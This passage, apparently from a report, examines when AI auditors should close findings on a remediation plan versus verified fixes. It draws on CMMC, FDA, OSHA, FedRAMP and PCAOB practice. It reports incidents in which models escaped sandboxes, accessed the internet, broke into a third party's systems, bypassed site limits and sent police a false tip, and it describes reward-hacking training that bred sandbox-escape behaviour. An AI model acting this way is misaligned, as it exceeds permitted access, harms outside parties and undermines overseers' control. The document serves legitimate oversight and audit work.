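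A contractor with gaps can receive a conditional status if it has a plan for fixing them. Under the department's rule on deferred work, *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* (2024), it must score at least 88 points, which is 0.8 times the number of requirements. According to SamSearch's *CMMC-AB Updates POA&M Rules for Level 2 Assessments*, the plan also may not include anything worth more than one point, or any of six one-point requirements listed in the rule. One of these is the system security plan, which describes how the contractor protects its systems. The Net Effect's *Understanding POAMs in CMMC 2.0* mentions an exception to the one-point limit. The contractor may defer a three-point gap if it uses encryption that lacks the required federal validation.

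| What the contractor missed | Score | Share of 110 | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten one-point requirements, none of them among the six | 100 | 90.9% | Yes |
| Ten one-point requirements, one of them among the six | 100 | 90.9% | No |
| 22 one-point requirements, none of them among the six | 88 | 80.0% | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| 23 one-point requirements, none of them among the six | 87 | 79.1% | No |
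| Unvalidated encryption and 19 permitted one-point requirements | 88 | 80.0% | Yes |
| One five-point requirement | 105 | 95.5% | No |

The contractor that missed one five-point requirement has the best score in the table but still fails, because good results elsewhere can't make up for an important gap. The 80% threshold is meant for contractors that miss many minor requirements.

Conditional status lasts at most 180 days under the department's contracting rule (Federal Register, 2025). If an outside assessor did the certification, that assessor must return before then to verify every deferred item, according to Ancitus' *Plan of Action & Milestones*. The deadline cannot be extended, and a contractor with any item still open on day 180 loses its status and has to start a new assessment. The programme's rollout is unsettled (Pivot Point Security refers to a "Phase 2 suspension" in 2026),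 but the design is still worth copying.

Before any assessor found a gap, the department had decided which ones could wait. This is the most useful part of its approach for AI. In certification, the auditor and the client can argue about whether a gap is minor when both already know the consequences of the answer. An AI developer could mark in its own framework which commitments it may never defer, and the board or a regulator could review the list. Assigning points would be harder, because frontier AI has nothing like 110 stable requirements with a settled order of importance. A 180-day deadline is also long for a company that may release several models in that time, so a deadline tied to the next major release would often be safer.

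### Warning letters

The FDA has different rules for before and after it sends a warning letter. Before sending one, it may rely on a firm's promise to correct its violations. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) tells officials to consider the firm's record, whether it knew of the problem and did not fix it, the risk from the product, and whether the proposed correction also covers related products and violations. They also consider the firm's documentation, timetable and progress so far, and whether the correction will last. If they decide to rely on the promise, the manual recommends telling the firm so in writing, and they verify the correction at the next inspection.

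Once the FDA has sent a warning letter, a firm's promise to correct the violations is no longer enough. Officials usually verify the corrections through a follow-up inspection soon after the promised completion date, though they can skip it if they have other verified and reliable information. If the inspection reveals other significant violations, officials can't send the close-out letter, even if the firm has corrected everything in the warning.

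The FDA is especially cautious about corrections that a firm can easily undo. A company can remove an illegal claim from its website and put it back the same day, so the agency may refuse to close a warning letter on the basis of website changes alone. Many AI safeguards are also easy to undo. A developer can switch a filter on for the auditor's test and off again when customers complain about blocked requests. For such a fix, the auditor would want one successful test and records of the setting over several weeks.

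The FDA may also decline to send a close-out letter when a firm merely says that the operation in question has stopped. This is a good precedent for findings about a model that the developer has since withdrawn. If the violation can't be corrected, the FDA never sends a close-out letter. An AI example would be a finding that outsiders had copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer could improve its security but couldn't get the copies back.

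### Arguments for closing on a plan

The usual argument for closing a finding based on a plan is that there aren't enough people to check everything. The IAEA team in the UK found that two authorities, the Health and Safety Executive and Healthcare Improvement Scotland, had become less able to do their work because they couldn't recruit and keep specialists and inspectors. AI auditing is a much younger field, and the people who could test a developer's safeguards can usually earn more by building them. Confirming a minor fix, such as a committee now signing its minutes, takes time that an auditor could use to look for more serious problems.

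This is a better reason to verify only some fixes than to call the others closed. Internal auditors already face this choice, and guidance from ACCA recommends deciding in advance whether to follow up every action, a particular category or a percentage. It also suggests agreeing how to report actions that management has completed but internal audit has not yet tested. An auditor who has no time to check a finding can leave it in a status like that with little downside, although a board that sees 200 open items every quarter will stop reading the list.

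Some fixes also take years. When the IAEA closed a recommendation about medical radiation in Spain, part of the necessary legislation was not due until the end of 2025 or 2026, seven or eight years after the finding. An AI developer may have to train a new model to remove a fault that it can't filter out of the old one. If the finding stays open for two years, the developer looks negligent even when it is doing everything it can, and an outside auditor on a six-month contract will be gone before the finding closes.

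But a long fix is a poor reason to stop tracking a finding, since the gap does harm for longer and the work has more chances to stall. The complaint about appearances is fair, and a separate label for findings with an accepted plan would address it. The contract is a real obstacle. Somebody would have to pay for a later visit, or internal audit would have to take over the finding.

Developers are likely to argue that if every finding stays on the record until an outsider has verified the fix, staff will learn to tell auditors as little as possible. This argument should be taken seriously in AI, where auditors depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them. The NRC makes a similar allowance for an operator without an approved programme, which can avoid a formal notice only if it found the violation itself.

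The operator gains only a lighter response from the regulator, though, and still has to restore compliance. An AI auditor could likewise credit the developer in the report for finding the problem, or recommend against a penalty, and still insist on checking the fix. If a developer would hide a problem just to avoid a retest, an auditor probably shouldn't accept its plans unchecked.

### Arguments against

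If an auditor closes a finding based on a plan, the fix may never happen or may not work, as with the overlooked research cluster. For some findings, that risk is reason enough to wait for verification. For others it matters little, because many failed fixes do no significant harm and verifying them all wastes money. This is why most of the regimes separate serious gaps from small ones.

Closing a finding also draws attention away from it, since an engineering manager with ten open findings and one closed one will work on the ten. Under the NRC's approach, the violation stays on the operator's own list, which works as long as the operator maintains the list and somebody inspects it. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must have a corrective action process, which the certifier audits, so a certified developer has part of what is needed. An auditor who relied on that process would still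 want to trace a few old findings through it to see whether the company had finished the fixes.

Readers who see only the totals may not be able to tell how much work is unfinished. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, announced the result of its own IAEA follow-up in *“IRRS” international audit mission* (2017). It reported 40 of 46 recommendations and suggestions as applied, or applied "subject to the completion of the measures currently being implemented". A reader can't tell from this whether France had finished 39 of them or 10. The label was honest, and the problem comes from adding the two categories together. The IAEA's report on Spain avoids this by labelling each item separately. But the people who publish a total are often the ones who most want it to look good, so an AI auditor should expect press releases to report "closed on plan" as "closed".

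### A test for when a plan is enough

These arguments depend mostly on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the fix is missing or fails, and h the expected harm per month while the gap remains. Let T be the number of months from the fix's due date until the next check that would happen anyway, and c the cost of verifying the fix at the due date.

Suppose that the developer promises a fix by 30 September. The auditor can plan to check it on that date, or can close the finding now and leave the matter to the next audit. If the fix works, the check achieves nothing and c is wasted. If the fix has failed, the gap does harm for another T months that a prompt check would have prevented, which comes to h × T. The fix fails with probability q, so the expected loss from not checking is q × h × T. Closure on plan is defensible only if

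q × h × T < c

Suppose the fix has a 20% chance of failing, the gap does $10,000 of harm a month, the next audit is 12 months away and a check costs $15,000. The expected loss without a check is 0.2 × $10,000 × 12 = $24,000, so the auditor should verify the fix. If the next audit were six months away, the expected loss would be $12,000 and the plan would be enough. Checking and not checking cost the same when the next audit is 7.5 months away.

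The formula omits harm before the due date because it happens whichever option the auditor chooses. Interim safeguards are the way to reduce that harm. The formula also omits the time needed to repair a failed fix, assuming the repair takes the same time no matter when somebody discovers the failure.

The hardest number to estimate is q. Auditors in other fields have measured how often promised fixes go unfinished, but nobody has such figures for frontier AI. However, the auditor only has to judge whether q, the chance of failure, is below c ÷ (h × T). In the example with the 12-month wait, that threshold is $15,000 ÷ $120,000, or 12.5%. The developer's own estimate is a poor guide; the hypothetical company, for example, would have put q close to zero on 30 September. The auditor should also use the value of q that applies when no retest is planned, because a team that expects one will probably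 do more careful work.

The harm considered should include harm to people outside the developer. A developer pays to check the fix but often bears only a small part of the damage, so if it counted only its own losses, it would close far too many findings on the basis of a plan alone.

A check that detects only half of all failures prevents only half the expected loss. In the example that is $12,000, so a $15,000 check is no longer worth the money. But improving the check would usually be better than skipping it.

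Small findings can also add up. Suppose an audit produces 20 of them, each with an expected loss of $6,000 and a separate checking cost of $10,000. The test would close each one on the basis of its plan. But a single return visit to check all 20 might cost $40,000, while the total expected loss is $120,000, and those totals are the right figures to compare. CMMC's 80% threshold is a cruder safeguard against small findings adding up.

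The existing rules are rough versions of this test. Certifiers limit h by accepting plans only for minor gaps, and T by returning for the next audit. CMMC limits h with its point values and T with its 180-day deadline. The NRC keeps h low by restricting its leniency to small violations, and tries to keep q low by inspecting the operator's programme. If the NRC's team now comes every three years instead of every two, T and the expected loss both rise by half for any fix that only the team would check.

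### Four AI findings

The following findings and numbers are invented, but they are roughly what an auditor might write down after an hour's discussion with the developer. In each case, the next audit is 12 months after the fix is due.

| Finding | q | h | q × h × T | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review committee's minutes often omit who attended | 30% | $200 | $720 | $2,000 | Close on plan |
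| 40 engineers with access to unreleased models missed their yearly security training | 25% | $2,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 | Verify, or move the next check forward |
| The release tool lets models reach staff without a safety review | 30% | $50,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 | Verify |
| A filter against help with biological weapons does not cover one route into the model | 20% | Unknown | Unknown | $200,000 | Verify regardless |

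Closing the finding about the minutes on plan is sensible, because the auditor would have to wait for several meetings and then read the minutes to verify the fix, and a failed fix would do little harm. Next year's auditor will probably read the minutes anyway. Low harm isn't enough on its own, though, because the auditor should check any fix that takes almost no effort to verify. An out-of-date address on the company's website would do even less harm, but the auditor could check the correction almost immediately.

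**The training** only just fails the test, and a slightly different guess about h would reverse the result. The auditor shouldn't spend long debating that guess, because the other numbers are easier to change. Moving the next check to nine months cuts the expected loss to $4,500, below the cost of checking. Alternatively, the developer could send its training records, and for about $1,000 the auditor might be able to compare them with the list of people who have access. Conditional closure would suit this finding, which would reopen automatically if the records didn't arrive.

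For the skipped review, the expected loss is more than four times the cost of the check. To justify closing the finding on the plan alone, the auditor would have to believe the chance of failure was below 6.7%, which is a lot of confidence to place in a first attempt at changing a release system.

The developer could reply that if manual approval of each release prevented 90% of the harm and stayed in place for the whole year, the expected loss would fall to $18,000 and the plan would pass.

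The auditor might still refuse to rely on these approvals, because they depend on a person remembering each one, and the control that failed in March was of the same kind. Nobody would be checking that the approvals continued, either.

The test can't settle the case of the biological weapons filter. The harm per month, h, is the chance of a catastrophe in that month multiplied by its cost. Suppose that cost is $10 billion, which is low for an attack that kills many people. If the monthly chance is one in a million, h is $10,000 and the expected loss over the year is $24,000, far less than the $200,000 check. If the chance is one in a thousand, h is $10 million and the expected loss is $24 million. The two options break even at a monthly chance of about one in 120,000, and nobody knows whether the true chance is higher or lower.

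A developer can't tell from experience whether a gap is safe to leave open. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a thousand each month, the developer would have a 98.8% chance of getting through the year without one, and would probably conclude that the gap was harmless. The risk also changes over time, because people who want to misuse a model look for unprotected routes, and it could jump on the day somebody posts one online.

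Money is also a bad measure of this kind of harm. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so its estimate of the loss leaves out any harm beyond bankruptcy. Next year's audit also can't undo an attack. With so little known, it makes sense to compare the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary check wastes $200,000, while wrongly closing the finding could cost $24 million on average and, in the worst case, lead to a great many deaths. The auditor should therefore require verified closure regardless of anyone's estimate of q, and the developer should shut the unprotected route until the auditor has seen the filter work on it.

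This exception could be stretched to cover almost every finding, because a frontier developer's whole safety framework is about catastrophic risk, and even the committee's minutes can be linked to a disaster, however remotely. A reasonable limit would be to apply the exception only where the failed control, alone or together with one other plausible failure, could allow a catastrophe. That would normally exclude the minutes and the late training. Whether it covers the skipped review depends on the model. If the next model to pass through the same release tool could give serious help with a biological weapon, the auditor should treat the skipped review like the missing filter, even though the tool hasn't changed.

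## Writing a remediation schedule that can be checked

An auditor who closes a finding based on a planned fix has only the schedule to rely on, and an auditor who waits for verification still needs the schedule to know what to test and when. Suppose a developer trains models that can browse the web and run code. Its policy is to stop any run within 30 minutes of the model reaching a system it should not. The auditor finds that a model got onto the internet during training in April. The monitoring system raised an alert after ten minutes, but the run went on for four hours. The developer's whole schedule for fixing this is "improve monitoring by Q3".

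Almost any change would keep that promise. The developer could add a dashboard in September and truthfully report an improvement. But the dashboard wouldn't fix the problem, because the monitoring had worked. The engineer on call saw the alert but had no way to stop another team's run.

Something similar happened at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet by exploiting an error in the company's settings for DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until two and a half hours later. A person started reviewing the alert three minutes after it went out, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*,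 so nearly all of the delay came after the review began.

A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced that it aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The September alert easily met the target for alerts. If a schedule had promised only faster alerts, the company could have counted the incident as a success.

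An auditor should ask for the cause and scope of the gap, a named owner, steps with the people and money to carry them out, and dated milestones. The schedule also needs an acceptance test that the fix has to pass, an interim safeguard, and a stated consequence for missing the date. Most of these elements come from older schemes.

### Workplace hazards and federal plans

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) abatement rule, 29 CFR 1903.19, sets out what an employer must do after OSHA cites it for a workplace hazard. In 1991, a GAO report called for changes to confirm that employers fix serious hazards. OSHA's *Abatement Verification* (1994) proposed the rule, and OSHA (1997) adopted it.

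Employers cited by OSHA must certify that they have fixed each hazard, and OSHA can issue another citation to an employer that does not certify. For some violations, employers must also send supporting documents, a plan and progress reports. The plan must include the steps for fixing the hazard, a schedule and, where necessary, measures to protect workers until it is fixed.

A certificate is still only the employer's word, so it doesn't verify that the finding is closed. But OSHA also makes employers tell workers about the fix and let them examine and copy the paperwork. AI developers could easily adopt this check. If the hypothetical developer had shown its staff the September report that its release tool covered every release, an engineer who used the older research cluster might have spotted the mistake the same day.

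OSHA also requires a warning tag, or a copy of the citation, on cited movable equipment. *Abatement verification*, J. J. Keller's copy of the regulation, defines this equipment as machines and devices that people use to do work and move within or between worksites. Workers who see the tag know about the hazard while the employer is still fixing it. AI models also move between teams, so a developer could attach a similar notice in the release tool, where the next team would see it.

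This works less well for the public, because attackers would learn where to look from a notice that a filter misses one route into a model. A tag is also only a warning, so it is a weak interim safeguard on its own.

US federal agencies track security weaknesses with a "plan of action and milestones", the kind of plan that CMMC's 180-day conditional status relies on. According to FedRAMP's *Agency Plans of Action and Milestones*, the early guidance had agencies identify each weakness, assign responsibility, estimate resources, set milestones and track the work. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, used to require cloud companies to keep these plans too, as its older page *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* shows.

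FedRAMP has since dropped that requirement. It found that the spreadsheets required a lot of manual tracking without always improving decisions about risk. Cloud companies now keep current information about their own weaknesses, and an agency writes a plan only for actions that the agency itself has to take. AI auditors should take this finding seriously, because a developer can fill in every column of a schedule and still not fix anything. FedRAMP's principle that a plan should belong to whoever can do the work is also worth copying.

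FedRAMP is changing its deadlines for acting on security weaknesses. The old deadlines were 30, 90 or 180 days after the scan that found the weakness, according to Lunato and Hughes, writing for a cloud company. The new ones, in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), depend on the possible harm, whether an attacker could probably exploit the weakness, and whether it is reachable from the internet. In the class with the shortest deadlines, a provider should act on the most harmful weaknesses within 12 hours if they are exploitable and reachable, within a day if they are exploitable but not reachable, and within eight days if exploitation is unlikely. The least urgent cases have a deadline of 192 days.

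Deadlines of hours or days don't carry over well to AI, since a company can often patch software overnight but may need months to retrain a model. Setting deadlines by exposure does carry over, so a fault in a model open to the public should have a shorter deadline than the same fault in a model that ten researchers can use.

FedRAMP's deadlines run from when the provider evaluates a weakness, so a slow evaluation postpones the deadline. The provider can also meet the deadline by making the weakness less dangerous, which FedRAMP calls "mitigation", instead of removing it, which FedRAMP calls "remediation". An AI auditor should watch for both problems. An AI developer's date could refer to either mitigation or remediation, so the auditor should ask which.

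The individual deadlines are worded as "should", but the rules as a whole become mandatory on 7 December 2026. A provider that isn't following them by then can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to every agency. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification, as it announced in June (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP also requires providers to treat a failure in their process for handling vulnerabilities as a vulnerability itself. An AI auditor could similarly record a missed milestone as a new finding.

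The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is the closest thing AI developers have to a checklist. One control includes remediation schedules in the developer's process for managing audits. Another requires a risk-based corrective action plan, with regular reports on its status. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to check that each plan is clearly tied to a finding and has formal approval from accountable people, such as the heads of machine learning and risk. Auditors should also confirm that the developer has retested the repaired model, including against attacks where applicable.

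Under the guidelines, auditors also check that the developer applies the fix at the right level, which may be the model, its training data or the surrounding infrastructure. This check matters for the hypothetical developer because its gap is in the infrastructure, and retraining the model wouldn't let an engineer stop a run. But the remediation control and its guidelines don't cover interim safeguards or missed dates, so an auditor would have to take those requirements from OSHA's and FedRAMP's rules.

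### Cause, scope and resources at an AI developer

With AI, the cause of a problem can be a research question. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which it described as motivated reasoning and recklessness. It suspected that some training tasks had contributed to these faults by rewarding cheating.

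Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says it was not the only cause. A schedule should record that sort of doubt and also address the part of the cause that is certain, which here was that someone had left internet access open by mistake.

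**Scope** had previously been too narrow at both companies. Anthropic admitted that its earlier work on containment and monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were taking a test of hacking ability, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. An auditor who accepted "all training runs" as the scope would have missed both problems.

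The fix can also miss part of its scope, as with the overlooked research cluster. In a real case, OpenAI had its own models look for ways out of its research systems after the September incident. They found routes to the internet through internal services for metrics, logging and authentication, which Infobae reports the company had left enabled after July.

Naming a particular model in the scope is risky because developers replace models so fast. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the July incident. By 7 August OpenAI had decided that an unreleased successor, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. A schedule that covered only Sol would have been out of date within weeks. OpenAI's new monitoring rule will still apply after Sol is replaced, because it covers training and evaluations with tools for every model of "Sol capability or higher", although somebody has to decide which models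 qualify.

The owner should be a person with authority over the engineers and systems involved. Auditors should also ask what staff and computing power are available, since a promise with no staff assigned to it will probably fail. By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated checks were flagging problems in training environments faster than people could review them. Monitoring also needs computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its own uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. If a developer promises to monitor all of its evaluations but has set aside no computing power for it, the auditor has good reason to doubt the scheduled date.

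Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their old jobs. An auditor could check a reassignment like this in the first week, long before there is a fix to test.

Some fixes depend on research that nobody has done yet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning training models to behave as intended, to prevent harm. A developer that promises to fix a model's recklessness by March is guessing, but it can promise to contain the model by then and to decide on that date what to do if the research has failed. For instance, it could commit to removing the model's browser access on 1 March unless the new training has cut rule-breaking to an agreed level.

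### Release gates

If a remediation schedule sets only a calendar date, the developer can release its next model before the fix is due. Suppose the fix is due in "Q3", meaning by 30 September, and the next model comes out on 15 August. The new model could run with the same gap for 46 days without the developer missing its deadline. A release gate prevents this by making the fix a condition of the release.

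A gate also gives managers a reason to find more engineers for remediation, because the developer loses sales or research time every week the release has to wait. Without a gate, a missed date may bring the developer only an awkward letter, while other people bear the risk.

OpenAI used gates heavily after July. It paused work in its research systems and let each workload resume only once that workload met the new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, gave no end date for the pause, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. However long it took to meet the requirements, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. By November it required a safety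 review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public.

These earlier gates are important because much of the danger now comes before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An auditor could reasonably ask developers to include the open findings in that documentation.

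But a gate needs a pass mark. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is rewriting, it does not deploy a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and sensible people could disagree about when that is. During the September pause, OpenAI's models kept finding flaws in its containment, and the company reported that the number of new flaws fell considerably as the campaign went on. The decline is encouraging, but "fell considerably" is not a pass mark, and a team that badly wanted to resume training could reach that conclusion too early.

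Anthropic's experience shows how a gate can let problems through. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only once they were fixed. But it also found cases in which human reviewers had dismissed flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anyone who can override a gate will come under pressure to do so. That person should work outside the release team, and the auditor should be able to read the reasons for every dismissal.

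A release gate alone doesn't help if the developer never makes another release, or if the gap is in a model that customers already use. Requiring the fix by a set date or before the next release, whichever comes first, covers both cases.

| What happens at the hypothetical developer | Fix due with a date only | Fix due with a gate only | Fix due with whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next release planned for 15 August | 30 September, after the release | 15 August, or the release waits | 15 August, or the release waits |
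| Next release planned for 15 November | 30 September | 15 November | 30 September |
| Developer cancels the next release | 30 September | Never | 30 September |

The schedule needs to define "release" to include internal use and major updates. Otherwise the developer could call a new model an update and release it before finishing the remediation.

Gates should be reserved for findings serious enough to need verified closure, and a date is enough for the rest. Developers will reasonably object to a gate that lets an auditor's minor complaint hold up a product worth billions of dollars. If every finding could block a release, developers would fight every finding, and auditors would be tempted to write fewer.

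### Interim safeguards

Anthropic provided a good example of an interim safeguard in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. In one case, on 18 July, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of the cases minimal.

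In response, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic had found these cases itself, but the same measure would have worked equally well for an audit finding.

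Cutting internet access during evaluations is a good stopgap mainly because it doesn't depend on monitoring, the control that failed. Anthropic had taken 72 days to notice the police tip, so a promise to watch more closely would have been a poor stopgap. A model with no connection can't send a tip even if nobody is watching. An outsider can also check the measure easily by trying to open a website from inside an evaluation.

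The restriction covers evaluations, but one of the reported cases happened in ordinary internal use. A company researcher was using Claude Mythos 5, which took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying. The restriction would not have prevented this. Anthropic also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour, and in a test the updated tools blocked all of the reported cases. Passing that test is a minimum standard, because the people who built the tools could study those cases beforehand.

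OpenAI's November account describes a more permanent arrangement. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes and virtual machines on clusters that are also cut off from the internet. It continues to test this isolation by having its strongest models look for ways out. Models learn to browse in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most other settings, including all internal use with tools, so its account covers the kind of case that Anthropic's restriction left out.

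OpenAI has also built a control that can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The control sits in the shared infrastructure, so each project doesn't need its own way to shut down. This would have solved the hypothetical developer's problem. It may help OpenAI less. If staff spent those two hours in September deciding whether to stop the run, a faster switch would have saved little time.

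Neither company has explained what would end its restriction. Anthropic wants its safeguards to be "reliable", and OpenAI is waiting for improvements that "justify broader internet access". An auditor should ask what test would end the restriction and who would sign off on it. The restriction should not expire on a set date, because the fix may be late.

An interim safeguard can work so well that the developer loses interest in the planned fix. That is sometimes fine. For example, if OpenAI finds that it can train good models offline indefinitely, then working offline is the permanent fix, and an auditor should verify it as one.

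### Rewriting the weak entry

The hypothetical developer and its auditor could replace "improve monitoring by Q3" with the following entry, agreed on 15 July.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The engineer on call can see an alert but cannot stop another team's run |
| Scope | All training, evaluation and internal use, on every cluster, in which a model at least as capable as the April one can use tools |
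| Owner | The head of infrastructure, by name |
| Steps and resources | Build one stop control for all clusters and train the on-call staff; four engineers until 15 September |
| Milestones | 31 July: full list of clusters, and the control works on one. 31 August: it works on all of them |
| Acceptance test | 30 surprise drills, at times and on clusters that the auditor picks; staff stop the run within 30 minutes of the first outside connection every time |
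| Interim safeguard | From 15 July, no live internet access for anything in scope until the fix passes the test |
| Deadline | 30 September or the next release, including release to staff, whichever comes first |
| If the developer misses it | The release waits, all runs with tools pause, and the board hears within five days |

The new entry replaces "monitoring" with stopping runs, because stopping is what failed in April. Its scope includes evaluations and every cluster, so the developer can't fix only the training system. The entry describes the models by capability because the April model may be gone by September. The head of infrastructure is a better owner than the head of monitoring, who could improve the alerts but couldn't give anyone the power to stop a run.

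The July milestone gives the auditor an early warning. If the developer can't even list its clusters by 31 July, it probably won't control them all by the end of August, but it still has time to add engineers.

The schedule now replaces "improve" with a test that the fix can fail. The 30-minute limit comes from the developer's own policy and starts when the model connects, so any delay in the alert counts toward it. In each drill, the model connects to a dummy server that the auditor has set up, so the interim safeguard can stay in place during the test.

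The number of drills also matters. A control that fails one time in ten would pass ten drills in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but 30 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Even 30 drills can't rule out rare failures, since a control that fails one time in a hundred would pass them all about 74% of the time. The auditor and the developer should agree on the number before the work starts. Otherwise, after 28 successes and two failures, the developer could easily persuade itself that the failures were flukes.

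Replaying an old incident is an easier test to run. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A replay is a reasonable test of detection, but it doesn't test whether a tired engineer would stop a live run at night.

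The interim safeguard makes the entry acceptable even if the work runs late. The last two rows replace "by Q3", which could have meant 1 July or 30 September and had no penalty attached. Agreeing on all of this might take the two sides a day or two, which would be too long for most findings. An owner, a date and a promise to send the next three sets of minutes would be enough for the finding that committee minutes omit who attended.

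## Verifying that a fix was made and works

When the developer reports that a fix is finished, the auditor has to decide what evidence is enough to close the finding. The auditor could take the developer's word, watch the fix in use for months, or choose something in between, and the more thorough options generally take more work. The table applies these options to the hypothetical developer whose release tool let a model reach staff without a safety review.

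| Evidence | What it would have shown in that case | Findings it can close |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | The company believed it had finished | Almost none |
| Documents | Somebody had written and approved the new rule | Policy findings, such as a framework that names no approver |
| Settings or code that the auditor inspects | The rule was active in the release tool | Simple security findings, such as too many people with access to a file |
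| The original test, repeated | Whether any model had skipped the committee since the fix | Security findings with one known cause, such as a server open to the internet |
| Fresh tests | Whether a dummy model could get out by another route | Most other security findings, and findings about model behaviour |
| Records of operation over time | Whether staff kept to the rule before a busy launch | Governance findings, and any control that people have to carry out |

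A signed statement is still useful, because a manager who has to sign one will probably ask a few questions first. An auditor who has only a statement, as METR and Redwood Research did for the fixes in their OpenAI pilot, can report the fix but shouldn't close the finding.

A document is sufficient evidence when the fix is a change to a document. For example, if a safety framework doesn't specify who approves amendments, adopting a version that does closes the gap, and the auditor only has to check that this version is in force. Whether people follow it is a governance matter and needs other evidence.

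Inspecting live settings is better than accepting a screenshot, since the auditor chooses what to open. If policy allows 20 people to download a model's weights and the audit found that 300 could, the auditor can count the names on the current access list. Inspection is much less useful for model behaviour. Nobody can yet read a model's weights and confirm that it will refuse to help with a cyberattack, so the auditor has to test the model by asking it for that help.

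Repeating the original test can miss a gap by chance. In the release tool case, comparing access logs with the committee's minutes exposed the overlooked research cluster in November only because somebody had released a model from there since September. Otherwise, the comparison would have shown no problem even though the route was still open. A new test that tried to release a dummy model from every cluster would not have depended on earlier releases. The auditor could have run it on 1 October and found the gap at least a month earlier.

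### Design and operating effectiveness

The PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, has a standard for almost exactly this problem, *AS 6115*. It applies after an auditor has reported a material weakness, meaning a flaw in a company's financial controls that could let a serious error into the accounts. A company that doesn't want to wait a year to show investors it has fixed the flaw can hire an auditor to report on whether the weakness still exists on a date that management chooses.

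The auditor has to test both the design of a control and its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It is operating effectively if it has worked that way in practice. The PCAOB states that evidence of good design alone does not give an auditor reasonable assurance that the weakness is gone.

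This distinction applies to the developer whose on-call engineer saw an alert but couldn't stop another team's run. The auditor would test the design of the new stop control by checking that a stop order reaches every cluster, then test its operation by running the surprise drills and seeing whether staff use it in time. Under the standard, the auditor also asks whether the person performing a control has the authority and qualifications to do so, which would have been enough to expose the original problem.

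Before any testing, management must state a control objective, and both management and the auditor must be satisfied that achieving it would eliminate the weakness. The wording matters because a company can meet a narrow objective while the weakness remains. On 30 September, the hypothetical developer would have met the objective "The release tool blocks unreviewed models" but not "No model reaches staff before the committee records a decision", because of the research cluster. The auditor must then examine every control needed to meet the objective, including unchanged ones.

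How long to test depends on how often the control runs. The PCAOB notes that a daily reconciliation gives an auditor enough evidence sooner than a broad company-level control does, and that controls over closing the accounts can typically be tested only when the accounts close. AI controls vary at least as much. A day of testing may be enough for a filter on a popular model because it handles so many requests, while a committee that reviews a new model every six weeks would need most of a year to produce eight decisions.

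Sometimes the auditor must also check the control's results. If the weakness was in how a company estimated its bad debts, the auditor ordinarily also checks that the estimate in the accounts is fair. The equivalent for a safety review would be to have someone else assess the dangers of one model the committee approved, because a committee can meet on time and record every decision but still approve models it shouldn't.

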